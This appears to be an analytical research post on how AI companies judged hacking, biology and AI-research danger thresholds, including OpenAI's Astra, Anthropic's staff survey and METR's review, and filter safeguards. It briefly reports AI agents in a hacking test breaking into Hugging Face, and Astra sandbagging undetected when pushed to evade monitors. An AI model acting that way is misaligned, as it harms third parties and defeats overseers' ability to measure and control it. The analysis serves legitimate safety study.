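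Both decisions were precautions. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that it was not certain the model had these capabilities but could not rule them out. The company had studied past hacking incidents that did severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced ways to exploit flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and performing consistently. GPT-5.4 Thinking reached the warning level on the company's test for each skill.

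The three hacking tests were rule-out tests, like most of Anthropic's biological ones, and all were easier than real attacks. One consisted of puzzles with pre-set routes to a solution, another covered only web applications, and the third used simulated networks that were tidier than real ones and lacked the defences of a hardened target. GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded in 80% of the simulated scenarios and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 73%, compared with 47% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

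Doubts about hacking don't always clear up quickly. In August OpenAI described its earlier models as "assessed" at High, but in September it again wrote of the first model it had "treated" as High.

### Astra, from doubt to finding

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of test results.

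A model can meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working ways to exploit them.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

OpenAI tightened its controls at once, though its policy did not explicitly require it to act on a doubt. It isolated test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection of the model's weights. Automated monitors read the model's reasoning and alerted security staff to risky actions. OpenAI also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements.

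Some of Astra's training had already stopped for another reason. AI agents running one of OpenAI's hacking tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it secured its training systems. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August.

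OpenAI's response in August probably shows more about its beliefs than the precautions of 2025 do, because a company needs a stronger reason to delay its next leading model than to add inexpensive safeguards. But the recent break-in was part of OpenAI's reason for the delay, so the cost of the delay doesn't show how likely OpenAI thought it was that Astra was Critical.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. It was the first model the company had placed at that level in any field. Two days later, OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra. The *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model OpenAI had ever broadly deployed. Ordinary users got a version that refuses or blocks much advanced hacking work. A small group of testers got fuller access, which OpenAI planned to extend to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak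 Blue.

### The evidence that settled it

Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one from memory instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public only between June and August. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

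The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes more direct evidence from trials against real software, including a widely used web browser and the core of an operating system. Staff gave Astra a goal, the software's source code and standard research tools. Human experts monitored the trials for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the model.

Astra broke through the browser's defences after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public one, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra's attack on the operating system succeeded within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers and withheld the technical details.

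Irregular, an outside security company, found a similar improvement but a clearer limit. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Irregular's result is hard to reconcile with a threshold that refers to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", and OpenAI does not explain how many successes count as many. OpenAI still had to judge whether Astra's abilities fitted the threshold's wording, but it could base that judgment on attacks that had worked. Anthropic had only a score on a written plan, and had to judge what it might imply about an attack that nobody had carried out.

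The trials also did not show how much harm Astra could do. They took place in a laboratory and, as far as OpenAI describes them, did not involve an organisation's security staff trying to stop an intruder. The harm would also depend on how quickly defenders repaired the flaws. OpenAI's finding that the model has the ability its threshold describes is still strong evidence that it would be dangerous without safeguards.

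### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

In AI research, Anthropic's threshold until February 2026 was AI R&D-4, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's whole job. By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, models had saturated most of its automated tests of this ability, and the company relied heavily on its employees' judgment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the next model, Opus 4.6, scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one set of research tests. On another set it scored 0.613, when a score below 0.6 would have led Anthropic to rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher.

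Anthropic then asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. At first, 11 answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already do it. Staff running the survey contacted the five who had answered "likely" or "already". Anthropic reported that these five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In its final count, none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

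The respondents doubted the model because it could not manage a week of loosely defined work by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They also thought it lacked taste and had trouble revising its plans when it learned something new. But they estimated that it raised their own productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, which would mean doubling their output.

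Anthropic did not rely on the survey alone. It had committed to writing a risk report for every leading model more capable than Opus 4.5, of the kind that crossing AI R&D-4 would have required. Anthropic explained in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 that it did this so that compliance with its policy would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. A risk report is a different safeguard, but the reasoning resembles that behind a precautionary activation.

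The sabotage report argues that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to have hidden, dangerous goals, and that monitoring and the model's own limits would make serious sabotage difficult. Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible". METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, reviewed the report in March. It agreed with the rating but found several supporting claims weak.

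### METR's objections

METR was more critical of the Risk Report's section on AI research, where Anthropic had rated the danger "very low". In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the rating but found that the published evidence was not enough to establish it.

Most of its objections concern the survey. The most reassuring answer available was that replacement was unlikely within three months, defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 respondents had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result. But an average estimate of 40% would be alarming, especially under a policy that required the company to show that a model was clearly below the threshold.

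The survey's wording may also have influenced people. Its title referred to the next safety level, and the table with the main question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Only employees whose answers implied a higher risk received follow-up messages. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had only summaries of those conversations. METR's earlier trials of software developers' productivity also made it sceptical that people can judge AI's effect on their own work.

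METR also objected to the final count in its original review, which it summarised in May (METR, 2026). Anthropic had counted one of the five people it contacted as believing the model was below the threshold, although that person had never directly answered the question. In its updated review, METR assumes that Anthropic will correct this. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of either version, but METR reports no redactions.

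METR also raised a more basic problem with Anthropic's argument, which was mainly that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy also covers models that "dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top research teams. If models did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results, research could move much faster even if people still chose its direction. Evidence that a model can't replace a whole researcher therefore doesn't show whether it could speed up research in this way.

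METR still accepted that the risk was very low, based on other evidence. Its own tests suggested that the model was not capable enough, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 substantially automating a dangerous field of research. Most of that evidence came after the release, so Anthropic could not have used it when deciding to release the model.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had taken a similar view of Opus 4.5. He thought it was very probably below the AI research threshold, but would have been much less sure if he had read only Anthropic's system card. His confidence came partly from METR's measurements and from the assumption that the model was not much more capable than its predecessors. He also criticised the rule for interpreting the survey, which required only a majority of employees to think the model could not automate a junior researcher's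 job. He argued that if a quarter thought it could, there would be a substantial chance they were right.

### Where the AI research threshold stands

Anthropic later reached the same conclusion with less confidence. In July 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research and was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. This finding is not directly comparable with the Opus 4.5 finding, because version 3 had replaced the earlier test of whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. By August, Anthropic had reworded the new threshold in more detail.

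The Risk Report of August 2026 again placed Anthropic's models below the threshold. According to Webull's story, Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code added to Anthropic's products and systems, and AI had made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic also lowered its confidence, because its most concrete tests were saturating. It raised its rating of the overall risk from "very low" in February to "low".

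In February the median respondent estimated that their own output had doubled, yet six months later, with better models, Anthropic did not think its research as a whole was moving twice as fast. The respondents may have overestimated their gains, as METR suspected. Or they may have been right about their own work, while waits for computing power, experiments and decisions still slowed the company's research. In either case, staff estimates are a poor substitute for measuring how fast research is advancing.

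Anthropic still uses one measure that compares models with its own researchers. Mowshowitz reports that an unreleased model scored 62.8% on it, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's lead over its successor suggests that small differences mean little, but the unreleased model's lead is larger. Anthropic also took a precaution with customers when it released Claude Fable 5, adding safeguards related to the development of leading language models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called these safeguards the damaging part of the company's safety story.

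OpenAI has been firmer in ruling out that its models have reached its own threshold, perhaps because that threshold is higher. OpenAI defines High capability in AI self-improvement as matching a strong mid-career research engineer. In March 2026 it ruled this out for GPT-5.4 Thinking, partly based on a test of 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. The best model solved about 8% of them. OpenAI later found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions, and replaced the set.

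A low score can give false reassurance if the test is faulty. On a newer test, Astra found and fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. OpenAI said this was still below the score it treats as a warning of High capability.

### Why hacking was quicker to test

When a model tries to hack a computer, testers can check whether it gained control, and they can use the same software that a real attacker would face. No one can ethically run the equivalent test with a biological weapon, so researchers have to use knowledge questions, written plans or harmless viruses, and then estimate how well the results carry over to an attack.

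The thresholds also differ in whose performance they describe. Critical hacking capability is the ability of a model working alone, so OpenAI could test the model without recruiting anyone, and a single successful attack shows that the model can carry out that attack. The biological threshold for novices concerns how much a model helps people, which takes a large controlled trial to measure. One novice's success is very weak evidence, because that person might have succeeded with a search engine.

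| | Hacking | Known biological weapons | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability in question | A model attacks hardened systems by itself | A model substantially helps a novice | A model automates or greatly speeds up research |
| What testers can observe | Whether an attack works | Knowledge, plans and harmless laboratory tasks | Short research tasks, staff opinions and the pace of progress |
| Time for the most direct test | 12 to 41 hours for each of OpenAI's two described targets | Eight weeks in the laboratory, with results six months later | Weeks or months of real work |
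| Position in September 2026 | OpenAI found that Astra had reached Critical | OpenAI still treated Astra as High as a precaution; Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could help novices | Both companies placed their models below their thresholds |

AI research falls between the other two in how easily it can be tested. Letting a model attempt a research task is legal and harmless, and a computer can often mark the result. But a researcher also has to choose problems, notice when an experiment is misleading and change plans over several weeks, and a test of the whole job would take about as long as the job itself. Short tasks with clear answers leave most of that out, and models already score near the maximum on many of them.

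The advantage in hacking is mainly that tests can confirm danger, because a working attack proves that the model has the ability. A failed attempt may mean only that the model needed more time, better tools or different instructions, so if Astra had failed against the browser and the operating system, OpenAI might still have been unable to rule out Critical capability.

Models that deliberately underperform on tests could make safety even harder to demonstrate. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when pushed to evade its monitors, but had no evidence that it did so without being pushed. A model that hides its ability could pass a test meant to rule out danger, but it could not fake a working attack on software that the testers control. This problem affects AI research most, because Anthropic and OpenAI still rely on ruling out the danger there.

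### What Astra's case can teach about the others

Astra shows that "cannot rule out" can reflect more than excessive caution, but such doubts are not always confirmed, since Google's Deep Think turned out to be below its threshold. Two resolved cases are far too few to estimate how often these doubts are justified. If we start with no view about that share and treat the cases as comparable, one confirmation out of two leaves it anywhere from about 9% to 91%. Even that range is too narrow, because the cases involve different companies, tests and dangers.

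Astra's results show why a finding about hacking should not much change our view of its abilities in biology. On a test of analysing programs without their source code, it solved 99% of the challenges when given four attempts, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its biology scores rose much less, and some fell. In an evaluation by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it scored 65.9% on questions about human pathogens and 61.6% on a test of specialist biology, compared with 66.5% and 67.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found the two models practically equal at predicting how well modified viruses used in gene therapy would assemble. Astra did improve on longer computational projects in biology, such as reproducing published AI models.

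The same assessment settled OpenAI's doubt about hacking but not its doubt about biology. Astra scored above the warning level on three of the four tests for High, but OpenAI thought two of those might be saturated. On the test of practical laboratory know-how, the model refused so many questions that it scored 63% if refusals counted as failures and 90% if they counted as successes. The warning level was 80%, so the result depended on how OpenAI treated the refusals. The company kept Astra's High safeguards as a precaution and said further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

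Anthropic reached a firmer view of biology that month, judging that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, though it acknowledged some uncertainty. Mythos 5.1 is much more capable than Opus 4, so this judgement does not show whether Opus 4 had that ability in May 2025, just as OpenAI's finding about Astra does not show whether GPT-5.3 Codex had reached High in February.

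## How useful were the models when the doubt arose?

Establishing how dangerous Opus 4 was in May 2025 would not be enough to show how wide the gap was. The argument for a narrow gap also depends on whether the models were only just becoming useful, and the answer varies with the type of work. Models could help programmers before Opus 4 came out, but neither Opus 4 nor ChatGPT agent could do a researcher's job unsupervised. Biology is harder to judge because many of the tests of the models' usefulness also measured their danger.

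### The length of task they could finish

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what AI agents can do in practice. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and times them. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the model works, and models that succeed are typically several times faster than people.

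The table gives METR's estimates for some of the models discussed so far.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 24 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 hour 41 minutes | 17 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |

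METR has no estimate for ChatGPT agent. But OpenAI placed it in the same family as o3 and found no improvement on software engineering and AI research tasks, so o3's estimate of two hours is a reasonable stand-in.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives o3 a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Such estimates are rough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026. The blogger ErnestScribbler calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) that a systematic error in the human completion times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4, that would mean anything from 44 minutes to almost four hours.

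How useful a two-hour horizon is depends on the user. Someone who can quickly check the result may be happy with a model that succeeds half the time, but someone who can't check it needs more reliability. At 80% reliability, Opus 4's horizon falls to 17 minutes. The companies' safety policies set thresholds for danger, however vague, but none for usefulness. "Only just useful" is therefore at least as unclear as "significant assistance".

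METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, with instructions clear enough for a new hire to follow, and a computer can mark the answers. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

### What researchers got from them in 2025

Anthropic tested Opus 4 on AI research, with uneven results. Its best attempt at making low-level code run faster achieved a speed-up of about 73 times, compared with about 16 for Sonnet 3.7. But its average speed-up in training a small language model was threefold, below an expert's fourfold. It solved about 40% of a set of software problems that would take a person more than an hour, and it did worse than Sonnet 3.7 on a newer set of research tasks. Anthropic's researchers reported some productivity gains from using it, but all agreed that it could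 not do the work of an entry-level colleague.

There was less evidence of real benefits in biology. OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that AI models were already helping scientists identify which drugs were most likely to succeed in human trials, but it did not say how much they helped. The specialists who tried ChatGPT agent the next month thought it could cut days of research to minutes. However, they had used it for only a few hours and were describing how fast it gathered knowledge about methods and equipment. They also warned of expensive mistakes.

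I have so far treated Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial as a test of danger, but it is also one of the better tests of usefulness from that summer because its tasks were ordinary laboratory work. Its results were modest, so nobody had shown that the models of mid-2025 were very useful or very dangerous when beginners used them for lab work.

### How much more useful models had become by late 2026

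In May 2026 METR estimated that the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was probably 16 hours or more, at least nine times Opus 4's. It warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer time horizons. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that by November models were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

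Multiplying a model's time horizon by ten takes a bigger improvement in ability from some starting points than from others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for a model than tasks that take people two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Opus 4's horizon was already past the range where difficulty hardly rises with task length, so the increase since then probably reflects a large improvement.

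Tests of usefulness can saturate, as tests of danger do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that METR's 12-hour time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all the tasks. But saturation is less of a problem for tests of usefulness, since people can still give a model real work and see whether it helps.

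By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for each workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*. That figure measures effort, which may not produce anything valuable. People still set the priorities and judged the results, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning.

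METR tested that kind of judgement directly by asking models to design new tests of AI systems. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR still rated recent models "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. Naam compared a projection from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. The ratios Naam reports imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Both are shorter than Opus 4's 17 minutes on METR's tasks, but this doesn't mean that models have become less useful since May 2025. Benchmark tasks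 and office work give different scales, so we can't measure progress by comparing a figure from one with a figure from the other.

Models may nonetheless have been speeding up AI research considerably. METR examined this at Anthropic in October 2026 and, according to Newsroom America, found that the pace of progress had possibly doubled. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the finding properly.

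### Results that count on both sides

Other tests besides LAB-Bench, the biology research benchmark that Anthropic used to look for danger, measure both usefulness and danger. SecureBio's creative biology questions are about engineering harmless organisms, but Anthropic used them as a weak sign of whether a model could help design new weapons. Opus 4 averaged 45% on them, while SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score about 10%. ChatGPT agent could almost always design DNA fragments for a common laboratory technique. OpenAI included this skill in its assessment of biological risk, but it would also save a graduate student some tedious work.

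The overlap extends to the rules for what a model may say. OpenAI's category of "high risk dual use biology" covers any substantial help with designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating biological agent. OpenAI acknowledges that such help could serve vaccine research.

Software has the same problem. Anthropic used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems, to check whether Opus 4 was becoming dangerously autonomous. METR gives priority to measurements that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, so its time horizon of 1 hour 41 minutes, which I used above as evidence of Opus 4's usefulness, is also evidence about the model's danger.

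If we use one score to locate both the useful level and the danger level, we will find no gap between them, even if one exists. For example, if we conclude from a model's human-level score on LAB-Bench both that it is useful to biologists and that we can't rule out danger, the two levels coincide only because we used the same threshold for both.

The gap between useful and dangerous AI depends on skills that LAB-Bench doesn't test. An attacker has to obtain a pathogen unnoticed and turn it into a weapon, which a vaccine researcher does not. A researcher has to choose a good question and interpret surprising results, which matters less to an attacker copying a known weapon. The capability level at which a model becomes dangerous could therefore be above or below the level at which it becomes useful, and we can't determine which from LAB-Bench.

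The gap also depends on the user's training. OpenAI's specialists expected ChatGPT agent to help people with laboratory experience the most, which suggests that models become useful to trained biologists before they become dangerous when used by novices. But if the danger is a trained biologist who wants to make a weapon, the same help could be used for research or for harm, and the gap may almost disappear. OpenAI's formal threshold covered only novices, but the company also prepared safeguards against experts using ChatGPT agent to make or modify known biological threats.

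### Choosing the use and the danger

The table compares some combinations of useful work and danger. The judgements about overlap are mine.

| Useful work | Danger | Overlap in skills |
|---|---|---|
| Helping trained biologists with research | Trained biologists making weapons | Very large |
| Helping trained biologists with research | Novices making known weapons | Large, but novices need more help |
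| Finding and repairing software flaws | Hacking | Large, but attackers must also exploit the flaws |
| Solving problems in mathematics | Novices making known weapons | Mostly general reasoning |
| AI safety research | Novices making known weapons | Mostly general reasoning and long-task skills |
| AI safety research | AI systems escaping human control | Probably large |

When useful and dangerous abilities overlap heavily, the gap between them stays small because a model can hardly acquire the useful ability without the dangerous one. The gap may also be small when they overlap little, but only because models happened to acquire both at about the same time. Different training data could have widened the gap.

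One of OpenAI's internal models, for example, has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. Someone could solve it without knowing how to grow a virus, and vice versa. A company's doubt about biological weapons is therefore weak evidence about how far a model that is useful for mathematics is from a dangerous one.

The same goes for safety research, which is mostly writing code, running experiments and thinking about the results. In May 2025 Opus 4 was well short of doing this work by itself, although Anthropic already doubted its safety in biology. If the doubt was justified, models can help novices make biological weapons before they can do safety research autonomously, so the gap between useful and dangerous is negative. Developers would then need safeguards against biological misuse before AI could do much safety research.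 They would still not know how close a model that needed those safeguards was to taking over.

### Do general skills raise every ability together?

One objection is that these abilities are less separate than they appear in the table. A model that is better at reasoning, using tools and staying on track through long tasks will also be better at mathematics, safety research and planning an attack. If so, doubt about whether a model has one of these abilities is a sign that the others will soon follow.

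Anthropic attributed part of Opus 4's progress on its biological tests to better tool use and better handling of multi-step tasks, skills that are useful in almost any field. METR found that time horizons were growing exponentially in other domains as well as in software.

But the abilities often don't improve together from one model to the next. GPT-5's software horizon was about three-quarters longer than o3's, but their biology scores were nearly the same. ChatGPT agent was better than o3 at biology questions that required extensive searching, but no better at hacking or AI research. A year later, Astra was much better at hacking than its predecessor but little better at most biology. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that recent gains may be smaller where it is hard to check whether an answer is right. Laboratory biology is one such area, since an experiment may take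 weeks to show that an answer is wrong.

Even if all abilities grew at the same rate, they could remain far apart. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Suppose a model's horizon in mathematics is 100 times its horizon in laboratory biology, and both double every four months. The biology horizon will need between six and seven doublings, or a little over two years, to reach today's mathematics horizon.

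The objection is strongest for the last row of the table. An AI system that can plan and carry out weeks of safety research has much of what it would need to work against the people overseeing it. That is a serious reason to expect a small gap for that combination, but the companies' doubts about biology in 2025 add little to it.

### Usefulness needs one success, safety needs many failures

People judge usefulness and danger by different standards. They accept that a model is useful when someone succeeds in using it. In biology they can't wait for the equivalent proof of danger, which would be an attack. OpenAI wrote that it would not be acceptable to "wait and see" whether one occurred before deciding which safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic's policy went further and treated a model as dangerous until staff could show that it was far enough below the threshold.

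The difference is reasonable, because a company may lose some customers if it wrongly believes its model is useful, but could contribute to a pandemic if it wrongly believes the model is safe. However, the difference distorts any estimate of the gap based on when usefulness and doubt first appeared.

Let U be the true useful level and D the true danger level, as before. Suppose testers can no longer rule out danger once a model is m points below D, and people recognise a model as useful only once it is k points above U. The apparent gap is then (D − m) − (U + k), which is the true gap minus (m + k). If U is 40, D is 70, m is 20 and k is 5, the true gap is 30 points but the apparent gap is only 5.

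The value of k is negative if companies and enthusiastic staff call a model useful before it is, and m could also be negative if testers fail to draw out a dangerous ability. But both companies designed their biological tests to give an early warning, so m was probably positive in 2025. The gap in biology was therefore probably wider than the timing of the announcements suggests, though nobody knows by how much.

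We could instead apply one standard to both sides. If we also required a demonstrated success before calling a model dangerous, we could not have set a danger level in biology from the 2025 models. If we called a model useful as soon as we couldn't rule out that it was, many models much older than Opus 4 would qualify. Either change would make the gap look wider.

Hacking is the exception, because OpenAI used working attacks to demonstrate Astra's danger. The attacks were also useful because OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers, who could then fix them. The evidence for a small gap between useful and dangerous AI is therefore better in hacking than in biology.

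### The effect of old baselines

Anthropic measured danger against what people could do with the tools available in 2023, and OpenAI against what they could do with those available in 2021. A scientist deciding whether a new model is worth using compares it with the tools they already have, which probably include last year's model.

In the planning trial, the size of Opus 4's benefit depended on the comparison group. People with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet, but only 1.5 times as high as people with Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released on the same day. If legitimate research had improved by the same amounts, a biologist who already used Sonnet 4 would have found Opus 4 only modestly more useful, while Anthropic's safety staff were worrying about the larger gain over the internet alone.

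A fixed baseline is sensible for judging danger because it catches increases that build up in small steps. But it is a mistake to compare a danger level measured against 2023 with a useful level measured against today. Models had become useful to programmers well before Opus 4 if we measure against 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of four minutes by METR's estimate. Measured against the tools of May 2025, Opus 4 added less danger than its figure of 2.53 suggests, so the danger level would be higher. Using either baseline for both levels gives a wider gap than mixing the two.

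## Do safeguards let a possibly dangerous model be useful all the same?

Anthropic and OpenAI define their danger levels for models without safeguards, but nearly everyone who used Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent had a version that blocked certain biological answers. A model with working safeguards has to be more capable than one without them before it adds substantially to the risk, so safeguards raise the danger level. They also raise the useful level for anyone whose legitimate questions they block. Safeguards leave more room for AI that is useful but not dangerous only if they raise the danger level more than the useful level.

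Suppose a model without filters becomes useful to vaccine researchers at a capability level of 60 and dangerous at 65. If filters raise those levels to 70 and 90, the gap between useful and dangerous grows from 5 points to 20. Programmers lose almost nothing because they rarely ask about viruses. But someone who steals the model gets it without the filters, so it is still dangerous at 65.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and rejects the idea that developers face fixed odds of disaster. In his view, whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and testing. This is true of a model that stays under its developer's control, as long as the safeguards work.

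### What ASL-3 added to Opus 4

Anthropic had trained all its models to refuse dangerous requests. For Opus 4 it added Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that check what users write and what the model answers, and block answers that contain banned material. Anthropic sorted possible uses into three groups: prohibited, permissible but close to dangerous, and clearly harmless. It then trained the classifiers on artificial examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

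Anthropic assumed that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. It therefore designed its classifiers to stop sustained help rather than to block single facts that anyone can look up.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes several further layers of protection. Slower, more powerful classifiers review conversations afterwards, too late to stop an answer, but they may reveal that someone got past the filters. Outsiders who report a general way around the filters can earn between $1,500 and $26,000, and contractors watch public forums and black markets for other workarounds. Staff can often fix a weakness within ten days. Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known way around the filters to exist on at most one day in every five to ten.

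Anthropic's safeguards would be a serious obstacle for an attacker who needs months of help, but a much smaller one for an attacker who needs only an afternoon of it. Anthropic admitted that its protection was weaker if a little guidance was enough.

Anthropic's best test results came from a public challenge with an earlier set of classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, only four did so on all eight, and each needed at least 33 hours. The classifiers on Opus 4 were smaller, and Anthropic had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to get past.

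The other half of ASL-3 uses more than 100 new security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. For example, two people must approve any access to the weights, and company computers run only approved software. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them at the limited speed, which gives security staff a chance to notice.

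### OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI also assumed that an attacker would need weeks or months of help. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, an article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Teran compares the company's rules for biological content to a traffic light. ChatGPT agent blocks red requests, which would directly help someone develop a weapon. It gives only general answers to yellow requests, which could serve either science or harm. It responds normally to green requests, such as those for basic scientific explanations.

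OpenAI trained the model to follow these rules and added automated monitors that pick out conversations about biology and then check whether the answers break the rules. Human reviewers also look for violations. The company can suspend accounts and, in extreme cases, contact the police.

Refusal rates don't measure all the usefulness lost in the yellow category, because a virologist who asks a detailed question and gets a vague reply may learn nothing even though the model didn't refuse.

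OpenAI added further safeguards for Astra, the model that reached its highest threshold for hacking. It trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it had flagged as possibly high-risk. It also began monitoring all of Astra's tool use for signs that the model itself was misbehaving, at what it called "significant compute cost". OpenAI says Astra still refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessor. That is an average, so a legitimate security researcher whose work looks suspicious may be worse off.

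### What the filters cost

Published tests show that safeguards burden ordinary users only slightly, and less than they used to. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) tested an early version on 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat service. It raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported that a new system flagged only 0.05% of live traffic, or one conversation in 2,000. Some of those must have been real attempts at misuse, so the rate of mistakes is even lower.

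The amount of computation the filters needed fell too. In the discussion of *claude 4 you safety and alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader guessed that the filters added about 1% to the computation needed to run Opus 4, and another guessed 4%, or possibly 10%. The new system that Cunningham and colleagues tested used about a fortieth as much computation as one of their earlier designs. That design had used about 50% more than the previous generation of filters, so the new system used about one twenty-seventh as much as that generation.

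Biologists paid much more than these averages suggest, as the table shows.

| Filters | What Anthropic tested them on | Share blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Early research version | 5,000 ordinary conversations | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters |
| New system, January 2026 | Live traffic | 0.05% |
| Experimental version, before and after an update | Graduate-level biology questions | 17.9%, then 21.5% |
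| Version for Opus 4, before release | Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3% |

Anthropic counted the blocked graduate-level questions as mistakes. It presented the 72.3% as a good result, because it wanted the filters to cover a broad range of harmful biology. But that test excludes some clearly hazardous information, so many of the blocked questions are probably ones a working virologist might ask.

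Anthropic called the blocked material "narrow", which is fair as a share of everything people ask Claude but not as a share of virology. If one conversation in a thousand is about practical virology, a filter could block 50% of those and still block only 0.05% of all traffic.

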